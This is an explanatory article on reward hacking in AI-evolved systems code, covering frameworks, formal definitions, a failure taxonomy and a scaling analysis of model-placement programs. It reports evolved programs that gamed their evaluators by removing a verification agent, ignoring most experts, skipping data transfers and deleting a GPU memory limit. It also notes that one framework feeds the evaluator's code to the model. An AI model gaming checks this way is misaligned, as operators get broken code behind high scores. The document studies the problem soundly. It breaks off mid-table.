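# Reward hacking in AI-evolved systems code: high benchmark scores, poor scalability and robustness

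## How does AI search write systems code, and what does its score measure?

In AI-driven code search, a large language model proposes many versions of a program, an evaluator program runs each version on test inputs and scores it, and the model bases its next proposals on the highest-scoring versions. Since 2025, computer scientists have used this method to rewrite the decision-making code inside databases, cloud services and clusters of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. The rewritten programs often score higher than the best human-written ones. Some of them also run far more slowly on large inputs, use much more memory, crash, or return worse answers on inputs that the evaluator does not test. Researchers call this problem reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

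### What systems programs do

A systems program manages a computing resource that other programs share. A scheduler decides the order in which waiting jobs run, a load balancer spreads work over several machines, and a placement policy decides what each machine holds, such as which language model goes on which GPU. Finding the best answer is usually infeasible. For one data-transfer problem on a network of 71 nodes, Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2026) count 2 to the power of 50,410 possible configurations in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*. Engineers therefore write heuristics, which are rules of thumb that give good answers quickly but without any guarantee.

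Such code often sits on the critical path, the chain of steps that must finish before a user gets a result. A database cannot start a batch of transactions until the scheduler has ordered them, so time spent scheduling delays the whole batch. Engineers therefore judge a heuristic by its worst cases as well as its average. A policy that saves 5% on an ordinary day but stalls for a minute during a traffic spike is a poor choice, because the operator most needs quick decisions during the spike. Anyone who can choose the inputs can also cause the stall deliberately. In *AICHILLES*, a study of hidden weaknesses in AI-evolved programs, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) treat excessive resource use as a possible route for denial-of-service attacks. They also argue that a plain human heuristic may keep a safety margin that the evaluator does not measure.

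### The search loop

The case for applying code search to systems software comes mainly from a group at UC Berkeley. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a new scheduler is easy to check because you can run it on some workloads (inputs such as batches of transactions) and measure its speed or cost. The decision-making code is also short, and simulators let each test run with few resources.

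One of their case studies shows how the loop runs. A mixture-of-experts model is a language model split into many sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of text activates only a few of them. GPUs that hold popular experts become overloaded, so a load balancer must copy those experts, spread the copies over the GPUs, and repeat this whenever demand shifts. The search started from a baseline program that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had published. This program sorted the experts by load and put each in turn on the least-loaded GPU with room, using a slow Python loop that took about 540 milliseconds. Each round of the search then went as follows.

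1. A prompt generator assembles the text for the language model: the statement of the problem, the relevant code, and often some earlier programs with their results.
2. The language model returns a candidate program, typically by editing the code in the prompt.
3. The evaluator runs the candidate on a predefined set of workloads. In this case a simulator of 168 lines replayed shifts in load taken from two public text collections. It measured how evenly the candidate spread the load and how long the rebalancing took, and the researchers averaged the two measures, with equal weight, into one score.
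4. A database stores the candidate with its output and its score.
5. A selector picks some of the stored programs for the next prompt, and the next round begins.

The loop stops when a score is high enough, the budget runs out or a researcher ends it. A person may watch and give advice, but the loop can run without anyone doing so or reading the code. Most searches use a simulator because a real system's code is often too long for the model's prompt and a simulated run can be orders of magnitude faster.

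The load-balancing search ran for 300 rounds, took about five hours and cost less than $10. Early candidates replaced the Python loop with operations that handle all the experts at once. Later ones assigned experts to GPUs in a snake pattern, left to right and then right to left, so that each GPU got a mix of heavy and light ones. The pattern sometimes made the balance worse, and it helped only when later candidates applied it at several stages of the algorithm. The final program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load as well as the original. An unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory, to which the researchers had access, took 19.6 milliseconds.

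### Four frameworks

Several groups have built software that runs this loop, and the versions differ mostly in what they carry from one round to the next.

The user gives Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve a problem definition, a starting program and a scoring function. According to Cheng and colleagues, AlphaEvolve keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, and an archive of good programs of different kinds, so that the search does not concentrate on one design.

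The Berkeley group mainly used OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve's main ideas. It lacks some of AlphaEvolve's features. Before each run, users choose a fixed balance between trying new designs and refining old ones.

*AdaEvolve* (Cemri, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts that balance during the run. For each island, it keeps a running average G of squared relative improvements and sets the chance of exploring in the next round at 0.1 + 0.6/(1 + √G). This chance is close to 0.7 when progress has stopped and falls as the island improves. AdaEvolve also gives more rounds to productive islands and prompts a language model for a new strategy when all of them stall.

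Engram, which Karimi and colleagues built at MIT, replaces the population with a sequence of AI agents that can run experiments and read the logs. Each agent archives its code and results, writes a short digest of what it learned, and hands over to a new agent. This lets a search continue with an idea that makes results worse at first. In one run, the cost of a data transfer rose from $772 to $1,104 before a later agent brought it down to $644. A search that keeps only high scorers would probably have dropped the idea at $1,104.

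A newer framework, *AgentDiscover* (2026), gives a coding agent a graph database of every idea and candidate already tried. Here too, a server scores each candidate and sends the result to the agent. Successive frameworks have kept fuller records of past attempts, but the evaluator's score is still the search's measure of progress.

### The reported gains

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on eleven tasks in networking, databases and AI infrastructure. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20. The evolved program outperformed the researchers' comparison program on nine tasks, matched it on one, and did worse on one, the compression of a model's weights. The comparison program was the best published one for some tasks and a simpler baseline for others. Writing the prompt and the evaluator took another few hours to a few days, but the total is still far less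 than the weeks or months a systems project normally takes.

The exact gains are uncertain because the paper's summary table and text give different figures. The load balancer's speedup is twofold in the table and fivefold in the text, and the improvement in transaction scheduling is 20% in the table and 34% in the text. Different students did the case studies over one summer, using different settings, which may explain some of the discrepancies.

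Within months, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a more uniform comparison in *Let the Barbarians In*. They ran three frameworks on ten tasks, with three runs each and 100 rounds per run. Their best load balancer was 13 times as fast as the laboratory's unpublished one, and their best model placement was 20.9% cheaper than the published solution. They found no improvement on multi-cloud data transfer. Each task cost at most $15 to $30. In a plain-language account with the same title, written for SIGOPS, a professional society of operating-systems researchers, the team repeats these results and warns that the AI will exploit loopholes in the evaluator.

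Five of the tasks matter most for what follows, because Zhou and colleagues later searched the evolved programs for weaknesses on exactly these.

- Model placement, known as Prism after the system it comes from, assigns several language models to a fixed set of GPUs so that no GPU runs short of the memory it needs for serving requests.
- Transaction scheduling chooses the order in which a database runs transactions that read and write the same records, so that they block one another as little as possible.
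- Expert load balancing copies the popular experts of a mixture-of-experts model and spreads the copies evenly over the GPUs.
- Multi-cloud transfer, or Cloudcast, picks the routes by which a large dataset travels from one cloud region to several others at the lowest price.
- Table reordering, or LLM-SQL, rearranges the rows and columns of a table that a language model reads row by row, so that neighbouring rows begin with the same text and the model can reuse earlier computation.

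According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, AdaEvolve scored 12% to 60% above the best human programs on four systems tasks. That range fits the best scores Cemri and colleagues report for four of these five tasks.

| Task | What the score rewards | Human program | AdaEvolve's best | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement | low memory pressure on the most strained GPU | 21.89 | 26.37 | +20% |
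| Transaction scheduling | early finish of the whole batch | 2,725 | 4,348 | +60% |
| Expert load balancing | even load and quick rebalancing | 0.1265 | 0.1453 | +15% |
| Table reordering | long shared beginnings and quick reordering | 0.692 | 0.775 | +12% |
| Multi-cloud transfer | low price (lower is better) | $626.2 | $637.1 | 2% dearer |

These figures are the best of three runs with whichever of two language models did better. Averages are sometimes much lower: for table reordering with GPT-5, the mean was 0.746, a gain of 8%. The percentages also depend on how each score was designed. The load-balancing score combines evenness with speed, so a 15% higher score does not mean the load is spread 15% more evenly. Karimi and colleagues list the human load balancer at 0.251, about twice the figure in the table, for a task from the same benchmark suite. Scores can be used to rank programs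 only when they come from the same evaluator.

Engram did better where the others had failed. Karimi and colleagues report that it beat the human program on eight of nine tasks, including multi-cloud transfer, where its solution cost $622 against the human program's $626. That result needed a stronger model, GPT-5.2. With the older o3 and a hint about strategy, Engram's ten runs averaged $662, worse than the human program.

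### How running time grows

Whether a program stays usable on larger inputs depends on how fast its running time grows, which computer scientists describe with big O notation. O(n), read "order n", means that the time rises roughly in proportion to the input size n, so ten times the input takes about ten times as long. O(n²) means that the time rises roughly with the square of n, so ten times the input takes about a hundred times as long. The notation drops constant factors, so an O(n²) program can be faster than an O(n) program on small inputs but too slow to use on large ones.

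For example, the human-written Berkeley transaction scheduler fills the schedule one position at a time. It randomly samples a few of the waiting transactions, works out how much each would delay the end of the batch, and appends the one that delays it least. With a sample of eight, it makes at most 4,000 trials for a batch of 500 transactions, and it runs in O(n) time. Cheng and colleagues then dropped the O(n) requirement, because some databases plan whole batches in advance. The search returned a program that tries every transaction in every position, which takes 250,000 trials in a single pass over the same batch. For 5,000 transactions, the human-written scheduler makes at most 40,000 trials, and the search's program makes 25 million per pass.

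Cheng and colleagues classify the evolved scheduler as O(n²), which matches the number of positions it tries. But the code they list re-evaluates the entire schedule at each trial, so the real growth is probably steeper. The evolved scheduler's schedules finished 34% sooner than the human program's. The evaluator measured only this finishing time, on five batches of 500 transactions each, so the additional 246,000 trials did not lower the evolved scheduler's score.

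### What the score records and what it leaves out

A score in this kind of search records certain quantities, on certain workloads, at certain sizes, and a person chose all of them.

According to Zhou and colleagues' description of the evaluators, the program's own running time counts in only two of the five tasks, load balancing and table reordering, and peak memory use counts in none. Where running time does count, researchers choose its weight. In their first paper, Cheng and colleagues scored a table-reordering program at 0.5 × hit rate + 0.5 × 1/(1 + seconds), where the hit rate is the share of text that the model can reuse. In their second, they changed the weights to 0.95 and 0.05. If a program with a hit rate of 0.70 slows from one second to nine, its score drops from 0.60 to 0.40 under the first formula but only from 0.69 to 0.67 under the second, where a rise of just over two percentage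 points in the hit rate makes up for the entire slowdown. One reason to prefer the second formula is that reordering takes little time compared with the language-model calls it saves, but it also means that a search can favor a much slower program for a small gain in reuse.

The benchmarks use few workloads. Table reordering has five datasets, and Cloudcast has one network map with five transfers. The evaluators check that an answer is valid, which means the data must reach every destination and a reordering may not drop a row. They can check this only on the inputs they run, so crashing on a sixth table would not lower a candidate's score.

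Batch size is the easiest omission to overlook because it does not look like a choice. The transaction evaluator never runs a batch of 5,000, so its score does not show whether a scheduler takes 10 or 100 times as long on 5,000 transactions as on 500. A time limit would stop only candidates that are too slow at 500.

A human engineer who writes a scheduler knows and follows most of these unwritten requirements. The search works from the prompt and the score, and some frameworks deliberately direct it toward the score. When an AdaEvolve run stalls, the framework gives a language model the evaluator's source code and instructs it to work out from the code "what is *actually* rewarded or penalized" and to propose ideas that will raise the score.

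## Is this reward hacking, overfitting or a badly chosen goal?

Researchers variously describe the problem with evolved programs as reward hacking, overfitting to the benchmark, or a goal that a person chose badly. These descriptions overlap but call for different fixes. Writing the score and the operator's real aim as separate formulas helps show where they differ.

### The score and the aim

Let B be the set of benchmark workloads, and let q(P, w) be the quality of the answer that program P gives on workload w, such as how early a batch of transactions finishes. In the simplest case the score S is an average:

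S(P) = average of q(P, w) over the workloads w in B

The operator who will run the program cares about more than this. Let D be the mix of workloads that the program will meet in use, each weighted by how often it occurs. Let t(P, w) be the program's running time and m(P, w) its peak memory use, and let λ and μ be the prices that the operator puts on a unit of each. The aim U is then:

U(P) = expected value over D of [q(P, w) − λ·t(P, w) − μ·m(P, w)], provided that P never crashes on a workload from D

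There are two gaps between these formulas. S leaves out every workload in D that is not in B, and it leaves out time and memory on all workloads, including those in B. When a search replaces the baseline P with an evolved program P′, the change in the aim is

ΔU = ΔS − (ΔS − ΔQ) − ΔC

where ΔS is the gain in score, ΔQ is the gain in average quality over D, and ΔC is the added cost of time and memory. The bracket is the part of the gain that does not carry over to real workloads. Suppose the score rises by 20 points, quality in use rises by 8, and the extra time and memory cost the equivalent of 10. The aim then changes by 20 − 12 − 10 = −2. Either gap alone would have left the operator better off than before, but the two together turn the gain into a loss.

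The gaps need separate attention because slow code can go unnoticed on any number of workloads if nobody times it, and timing won't catch a crash on an untested input. Scalability regressions often fall into both gaps, so catching them requires timing the code on large inputs.

Even an evaluator that measures running time needs a value for λ, which researchers find hard to choose. Cheng and colleagues write that they struggled to decide how much rebalancing time should count against evenness in the load-balancing score. In transaction scheduling, the simulator counts every database operation as one unit of time, so subtracting the scheduler's own running time in seconds from the score also requires choosing a conversion rate.

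### When a score is hackable

AI safety researchers have a formal definition of reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They work in the setting of reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a numerical reward. They call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. With programs in place of policies, the score S is hackable if there are two programs for which

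S(P′) > S(P) and U(P′) < U(P)

Almost any score that omits running time is hackable in this sense. If a program's answers have room for improvement, a modified version could give slightly better answers but wait ten minutes before returning them. It would score higher while serving the intended goal less well.

Skalse and colleagues also prove more generally that if the available policies include every way of choosing actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Other unhackable proxies exist over a finite set of policies. An imperfect score is therefore normally hackable. This means that a harmful policy with a high score exists, but a particular search may not have found it.

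Zhou and colleagues use a different test for their hidden weaknesses. They look for a single valid workload on which the evolved program does worse than the baseline in one of four ways:

- it crashes or returns an invalid result where the baseline succeeds;
- it takes more than F_t times as long as the baseline, where the tester chooses F_t;
- it uses more than F_m times as much memory, where the tester chooses F_m;
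- it returns an answer of lower quality.

The condition on quality has no margin like F_t, so formally even a tiny shortfall counts, although the researchers also want their reported workloads to show a significant gap. Few heuristics beat another on every possible input, so a careful human rewrite would probably fail this condition on some input too.

U is an average, so finding one bad workload is weaker evidence than a fall in U. Suppose an evolved program gains 5 points on ordinary workloads and loses 100 on a rare kind. The operator is worse off on average only if the rare kind makes up more than 5/105, or one in 21, of all workloads. Below that frequency, the program has a hidden weakness but still serves the aim better than the baseline.

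There are two exceptions. First, U as written above allows no crashes, so code that crashes on even one workload from D fails it. Second, an attacker who can choose the inputs can make a rare kind of workload as common as they like, so for security it is right to look for a single bad workload.

### Four cases

Under the definition, programs that get a high score without doing the task are clearly reward hacking. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues evolved a team of language-model agents that write software together. The evaluator counted the team's failures of coordination, memory and communication and gave a score of 1/(1 + number of failures), so a team with four failures scored 0.2 and a team with one scored 0.5. On a separate set of programming tasks, the team's success rate rose from 40% for the starting program to 47% and then 53% in two evolved versions. The researchers then let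 the search change the number and types of agents, and it removed the agent that verified the others' work. This eliminated the penalties for verification failures, because the team no longer did any verification, but the success rate fell to 30%.

Cheng and colleagues call this reward hacking, and it fits the formal definition. They also report in the same paper that some candidates in their multi-agent work bypassed one stage of the evaluation pipeline and scored highly without performing the full task. An appendix describes candidates skipping a required stage of the algorithm. This is probably the same behaviour, so it is unclear whether those programs skipped a test or part of the work.

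The group's second paper has three more examples, all from the tasks described earlier. According to Cheng and colleagues, one load balancer achieved an even load by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. A data-transfer program cut its costs by 90% by not sending some of the data. A model-placement program deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit, caught the resulting error, and continued as if there were no limit. A person who knew the task would reject all three programs, whatever workloads they ran on.

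Programs tuned to the benchmark are harder to classify. Such a program does the whole task but relies on patterns in the benchmark that other workloads lack. Suppose one gains 20 points over the baseline on the benchmark and 5 in use. It is overfitted, but the operator is still better off. Now suppose the search discarded another candidate that gained 15 points on the benchmark and 12 in use. Choosing the first program over the second raised the benchmark score but lowered performance in use. The formal definition covers any pair of programs, so this score is hackable even though the search improved on the baseline.

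The Berkeley group's main example of overfitting concerns spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but that the provider can take back at any time. A scheduling policy must decide when to use them without missing a job's deadline. Cheng and colleagues write that a search run on only one pattern of availability produced a policy that did worse on unseen workloads. Their appendix gives this claim little support. It compares a search on 3% of the training data with a search on all of it, and describes the cost curves as similar in shape, with the three policies ranked in the same order both times. Overfitting is a real risk here, but this experiment is weak evidence of how large that risk is.

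A third case is a program that is slower under conditions nobody timed. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the stated goal, as transaction scheduling shows. When Cheng and colleagues imposed an O(n) limit, they listed exhaustive comparison of the waiting transactions as one of the search's pitfalls. After they dropped the limit, a similar technique became the core of the winning program.

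Whether the slower scheduler works against the goal depends on how its extra running time compares with the time its schedules save. If a batch takes 10 seconds under the human program's schedule and the evolved schedule is 34% shorter, the operator gains as long as the new scheduler needs less than 3.4 extra seconds to produce it. A database that can plan the next batch while the current one runs might tolerate a longer delay. The same question applies to the model-placement program that Zhou and colleagues first inspected by hand, which scored higher than the human program but slows down more as GPUs are added.

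In the last case, the code looks overfitted, but this is not a fault. Suppose an operator runs the same five jobs every night and will never run anything else. D then contains the same workloads as B, so the first gap disappears. If the program also stays within its time and memory limits, a higher score means a better program, even if the code would do badly on a sixth job.

There is a reasonable argument for building such programs on purpose. A general heuristic trades some performance on each workload for the ability to handle all of them, which an operator with a narrow, stable workload doesn't need. Engineers have usually accepted this loss because writing a new heuristic for each site takes too long, but a search that costs $15 weakens that reason. Cheng and colleagues make a related point about transaction scheduling, where the search quickly adapted the algorithm to new constraints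 that would normally require a redesign by hand. The Vulcan framework goes further by searching for heuristics that fit one workload and one set of hardware.

The argument holds only while D stays narrow. Customers change their habits, companies add machines, and attackers send inputs that no ordinary user would. An operator who wants a specialised program therefore can't just assume that D equals B, and has to write down which workloads the program is for, watch for others, and keep the general program ready to take over.

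Whether a program is overfitted or legitimately specialised depends on where it will run, so the code alone cannot settle the question. Zhou and colleagues' test cannot distinguish the two either, because it covers every valid workload, including ones a particular operator will never meet. An operator with a narrow workload could restrict the test to that range, and any weakness it still found would matter to that operator.

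### The Berkeley classification of failures

Cheng and colleagues treat reward hacking, overfitting and misaligned objectives as separate types of failure. They used a language model to judge 420 traces (records from their searches) and sorted the failures into three groups. Runtime errors occur when a candidate does not compile, does not connect to the evaluator, or exceeds a time or memory limit. Search failures occur when a run stops making progress because it settles on one design too early, repeats itself, or makes contradictory edits. Algorithm failures occur when a program runs but is flawed or no better than the baseline. This last group has four types, and the two Berkeley papers together suggest a fix for each.

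| Algorithm failure | Meaning | Example | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned objectives | The program ignores an important constraint | Higher throughput, but responses miss their promised time limit | Score several properties together |
| Sub-optimal optimisations | The program makes shallow changes in place of a better algorithm | A load balancer that swaps custom operations for library ones | Restrict access to ready-made library functions |
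| Overfitting | The program does worse on unseen traces | A spot-instance policy that fails on new patterns of availability | Use more varied tests, a separate validation set and a penalty on code length |
| Reward hacking | The program exploits a loophole in the evaluator | A multi-agent system that skips a required stage | Restrict which code the search may edit, and add adversarial tests |

The classification does not show how common reward hacking is. Cheng and colleagues attribute about a third of the failures to runtime errors and roughly half to search failures. The four algorithm types together make up the remaining share, about a sixth, and the paper does not give a figure for each type.

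Even that sixth probably excludes many of the failures that matter here. A judge that reads the record of a search can easily detect a crash or a stalled run. It is much less likely to detect that the winning program would take an hour on a batch ten times larger, because nobody ran that batch. The figures are also shares of failures, so they do not give the chance that a finished program has any of these faults.

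These types can overlap. The load balancer that ignored 97% of the experts is an example of reward hacking because it exploited a loophole, but also of misaligned objectives because it broke the constraint that every expert needs a place on some GPU. Cheng and colleagues recognise this overlap and recommend combining several measures in the score to defend against both.

### The dispute over the word

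Zhou and colleagues use the term more loosely. After inspecting the evolved model-placement programs, they write that AI can replace a simple algorithm with a complex one that "reward hacks" (their quotation marks) on a small set of benchmark workloads and ignores scalability. They found no program that skipped a stage or deleted a limit, and elsewhere they say one of the same programs overfits. In the Berkeley classification, most of the programs' weaknesses would come under other headings. Slow running and high memory use would be misaligned objectives, and worse answers on new workloads would be overfitting.

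The case against calling these programs reward hackers is that the search found what people asked for, which was schedules that finish early on five batches. If they also wanted quick scheduling on batches of 5,000, they should have measured it. On this view, the word "hacking" shifts the blame from the people who wrote the evaluator to the program. It also suggests cheating, which describes a transfer program that fails to send the data better than a slow scheduler that returns a valid schedule.

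The researchers behind AdaEvolve and Engram seem to take roughly this position. Zhou and colleagues told them about the weaknesses before publication, and report that they acknowledged that when an evaluator rewards only the benchmark score, a stronger search may exploit that objective more aggressively and reveal gaps in the evaluator. By this account, they place the fault in the evaluator but also concede that the search exploits the objective. The wording is Zhou and colleagues' paraphrase, so it doesn't show how the developers themselves would use the term.

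The opposing view is that "reward hacking" means getting a high score without achieving the purpose of the score, regardless of intent. The formal definition supports this view because it compares two programs on two measures and does not mention intent, deception or loopholes. An evolutionary search also has no intentions to inspect. Even in the plainest example, the removal of the verification agent, Cheng and colleagues attribute the result to the penalty on verification failures and do not suggest that the model meant to cheat.

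Saying that the search did what people asked doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the load balancer that ignored 97% of the experts also did what its score rewarded. Cheng and colleagues corrected it by changing the evaluator, which now requires at least one copy of every expert. Every case of reward hacking involves a faulty evaluator, so that fault can't distinguish the load balancer from the slow scheduler. A better test is whether someone who read the program alongside the task description would reject its answers as invalid. They would reject the load balancer's answers but accept the scheduler's, and their remaining question would be about its speed.

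If the broad meaning of reward hacking covers every gap between a score and its purpose, it also covers an engineer's ordinary tuning of a database to a standard benchmark. The term then no longer distinguishes a program that omits the work from one that does it a little too slowly. The formal definition is better for judging whether a program harmed the operator's aim, while the Berkeley categories are more useful for explaining how the harm came about.

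### Why the name matters for the repair

Labeling a slow scheduler as reward hacking will probably lead someone to the wrong remedy. For reward hacking, Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley recommend letting the search edit only selected parts of a file, so that it cannot change the evaluator's assumptions. This would have protected the memory limit in the model-placement task, because the limit can sit outside the editable section. It would not fix a slow algorithm, because the algorithm is inside the one function that the search is supposed to rewrite.

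Calling the problem overfitting can mislead in a similar way. The usual remedy for overfitting is to test the program on held-out workloads, and researchers have used such tests to measure how much visible scores overstate a program's quality. But if the held-out test uses the same scoring code, it reveals only problems caused by workloads missing from the benchmark. A load balancer that ignores most of the experts will score well on any workload, because the loophole is in the scoring formula. A scheduler whose running time isn't measured will keep its high score on new batches of the same size. Of the three faults, only tuning to the benchmark traces reliably lowers the held-out score.

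If the fault is treated as a badly chosen goal, a third repair is to add the missing property to the score or set a limit on it. This directly fixes slow or memory-hungry programs, as long as the evaluator also runs inputs large enough to reveal the problem. But someone has to think of the property first. The Berkeley group required a copy of every expert only after a search had exploited the lack of that rule. If stronger searches do find such gaps more readily, as the framework developers reportedly accept, an evaluator that was once good enough may not be for a stronger search on the same task.

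## How did an evolved model-placement program raise its score and scale worse?

Zhou and colleagues first noticed hidden weaknesses in evolved programs on the model-placement task, where the programs are simple enough to compare line by line. They examined two programs that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, one evolved with OpenEvolve and the other with Engram. Both beat the human program on the benchmark, but they slow down much more than it does as the cluster grows, and on some new workloads an evolved program places the models worse.

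### Sharing GPUs between models

Companies that sell access to language models host many models that few people use. Giving each one its own GPU is wasteful, since their production GPUs are often busy less than 30% of the time. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that lets several models share one GPU and its memory.

That memory holds a model's weights and its key-value (KV) cache. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they take up a fixed amount of space, about 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and to pick each one it uses intermediate results, called keys and values, from all the earlier tokens. The KV cache stores these results so that the GPU doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of each text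 and the number of texts in progress. When it runs out of room, the system has to interrupt or evict work, and users wait longer.

The placement decides which models compete for the same memory. M models can go on G GPUs in G to the power of M ways, which for 50 models and 8 GPUs is about 10 to the power of 45. Nobody knows in advance how long the answers will be either, so Prism doesn't try to predict the exact memory needs. It uses a rough measure, the KV pressure ratio (KVPR):

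KVPR of a GPU = total demand of its models ÷ memory left for the cache

demand of a model = tokens per second × cache memory per token ÷ time allowed per token

A model with a tight deadline therefore counts for more than one whose users can wait. The memory left for the cache is the GPU's memory minus the weights of all the models on it. Adding a model raises the pressure in two ways, because its demand increases the numerator and its weights reduce the denominator. A large model can still raise the pressure a lot through its weights, even if hardly anyone uses it.

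### How the score uses KVPR

The evaluator runs a program on a set of test cases, finds the most pressured GPU in each resulting placement, averages these worst pressures, and takes the inverse. A higher score means more spare memory on the most pressured GPU. *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, a January 2026 blog post by Xing, Qiao and colleagues from the Prism and Berkeley teams, describes a similar score that combines 1/(highest KVPR) with the share of runs that execute successfully. Neither score includes the program's running time, even though the post says that practical heuristics for this problem must be "fast enough to run online".

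If the score is simply the inverse of average worst pressure, the human program's 21.89 corresponds to a pressure of about 0.046. When Zhou and colleagues reran AdaEvolve, its program scored 26.25, which corresponds to 0.038, or 17% less pressure. Cheng and colleagues report a 20.9% cost saving for this task, but the score measures memory pressure, not money. Lower pressure should help a provider meet more deadlines or use fewer GPUs. The simulator doesn't measure either effect, and Xing and colleagues list trials on real GPUs as a next step.

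### Three programs for the same task

The human-written program has 45 lines. It sorts the models by demand and places them one at a time, highest first. For each model, it checks every GPU once and picks the one with the lowest current KVPR among the GPUs with room. It never moves a model after placing it.

This rule compares the GPUs before the new model is placed, so it does not account for the cache space that the model's weights will take. Yu and colleagues write that the scheduler minimises the *resulting* pressure, but the algorithm they list compares current pressures. Part of the evolved programs' gain may come from doing what the text describes.

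OpenEvolve's program has 66 lines and keeps the single pass. It changes the order, sorting the models by demand multiplied by size. It also changes how it picks a GPU. For each candidate GPU it works out f, the pressure that GPU would have with the new model on it, and then scans all the other GPUs to find m, the highest pressure among them. The model goes to the GPU with the lowest value of

f × (1 + 0.1 × max(0, f − m))

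The second factor is a penalty on any choice that would create a new worst GPU.

Engram's program has 456 lines and replaces the single pass with a search. It builds a complete placement for every combination of several placement rules and several model orderings, then tries to improve each placement. In each of 25 rounds, it tries swapping models between every pair of GPUs and keeps a swap if it lowers the highest KVPR in the cluster. It also tries moving single models.

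OpenEvolve has made the same kind of local repairs as Engram. Xing and colleagues ran it with older models, GPT-4o and o3, and started it from a deliberately poor program that put each model on the first GPU with room. Within three iterations, the search had roughly reproduced the human algorithm. They then started it from the human algorithm, and it added a look-ahead to the resulting pressures, as well as single moves and pairwise swaps. These changes raised the score by 17%.

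The program's extra complexity may add little even to its benchmark score. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, three frameworks using GPT-5 reached average scores of 26.19, 26.23 and 26.26. Such close scores suggest that little improvement is possible above 26 on these test cases, and that fairly simple changes achieve most of the gain.

### Counting the steps

The human-written program checks the pressure of G GPUs for each of M models. If each check counts as one step, the program takes M × G steps, or O(MG). Sorting the models first adds little to the total.

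OpenEvolve's program also considers G GPUs for each model, but for each GPU it scans the others again to find m. Placing one model therefore takes about G² steps, and placing all M models takes about MG² steps, or O(MG²), which is G times as many as the human program takes. With 50 models on 8 GPUs, the evolved program takes 3,200 steps and the human program takes 400. With 500 models on 128 GPUs, the evolved program takes 8,192,000 steps and the human program takes 64,000.

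Zhou and colleagues give no formula for Engram's program, but the loops they print allow an estimate. If the models are spread evenly, each GPU holds M/G of them, and a pair of GPUs offers (M/G)² possible swaps. There are G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so one round tests about M²/2 swaps. Each test needs the highest pressure in the cluster, which means looking at G GPUs. Over 25 rounds this comes to

25 × (M/G)² × G(G − 1)/2 × G = 12.5 × M² × (G − 1) steps

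for a single starting placement. The program would do less if it skipped unpromising swaps or stopped early. On the other hand, it repeats the repair for every combination of rule and order.

| Cluster | Human program | OpenEvolve's program | Engram's program, one starting placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 models, 8 GPUs | 400 | 3,200 | 218,750 |
| 58 models, 32 GPUs | 1,856 | 59,392 | about 1.3 million |
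| 500 models, 128 GPUs | 64,000 | 8,192,000 | about 397 million |

Doubling the number of models doubles the work for the human-written program and OpenEvolve's program, but quadruples it for Engram's program. If the numbers of models and GPUs both double, the human-written program does four times the work and both evolved programs do about eight times.

If each step takes a microsecond, which is plausible for plain Python code, the human program would need 0.06 seconds on the largest cluster in the table, OpenEvolve's would need 8 seconds, and Engram's would need more than six minutes for each starting placement. On the middle cluster, which is the size of the largest test in the Prism paper, OpenEvolve's program would need only 0.06 seconds, so its worse scaling would do no harm.

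Zhou and colleagues also print a table that gives O(M + G) for the human program and O(MG) for AdaEvolve's. They introduce it as a comparison of memory, and if the figures are for memory, they don't contradict this count. The human program stores a few numbers per model and per GPU, while AdaEvolve's stores a cost for every pairing of the two. The caption doesn't mention memory, though, and the figures would be wrong as running times for the loops shown, where the human program takes M × G steps.

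### A scan that the program did not need

OpenEvolve's program could make the same choices in O(MG) time. For each candidate GPU, the highest pressure among the other GPUs is the highest in the cluster, unless the candidate is the most pressured GPU, in which case it is the second-highest. The program could therefore scan the cluster once per model, store the two highest pressures, and use them for every candidate. With 500 models and 128 GPUs, this takes about 128,000 steps instead of 8,192,000. A programmer who cared about speed would probably spot the shortcut, but the search didn't favor it because both versions get the same score.

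The penalty that needs the scan probably does little for the score. Worst pressures on the benchmark average about 0.04, so if the program measures pressure in the same units as the evaluator, the penalty typically changes a GPU's value by less than half a percent, enough to decide only between GPUs that are almost tied. Much of the added running time therefore seems to have improved the score very little, unlike the extra time a scheduler might spend searching for a better answer.

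### Why some placements get worse

Zhou and colleagues found that the evolved programs can also return worse placements than the human-written one on new workloads. They attribute the regression in OpenEvolve's program to two assumptions that suited the benchmark but are not part of the objective: that large models should be placed early, and that GPUs with high projected pressure should be avoided. They expect the rule to work poorly on workloads with many small, busy models, and on workloads where reaching a good final placement requires using a high-pressure GPU along the way.

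Sorting by size can help on one workload and hurt on another. In a small example with invented numbers, two GPUs have 80 GB of memory each.

In the first workload, model L takes 50 GB and has a demand of 3. Models P and Q take 10 GB each and have demands of 7 and 6. The human program places P on GPU 1 and Q on GPU 2. GPU 2 then has the lower pressure, so L goes there too, and its weights take 50 of the remaining 70 GB. OpenEvolve's program multiplies demand by size, which gives 150 for L, 70 for P and 60 for Q, so it places L first and then puts P and Q on the other GPU.

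In the second workload, model H takes 2 GB and has a demand of 12, while models A and B each take 10 GB and have a demand of 6. The human program places H first, and A and B end up together on the other GPU. OpenEvolve's program multiplies size by demand, which gives 60 for A, 60 for B and 24 for H, so it places H last. By then A and B are on separate GPUs, and H, the busiest model, has to share with one of them.

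| Workload | Program | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | Worst KVPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large, quiet model | Human | P: 7/70 = 0.100 | Q and L: 9/20 = 0.450 | 0.450 |
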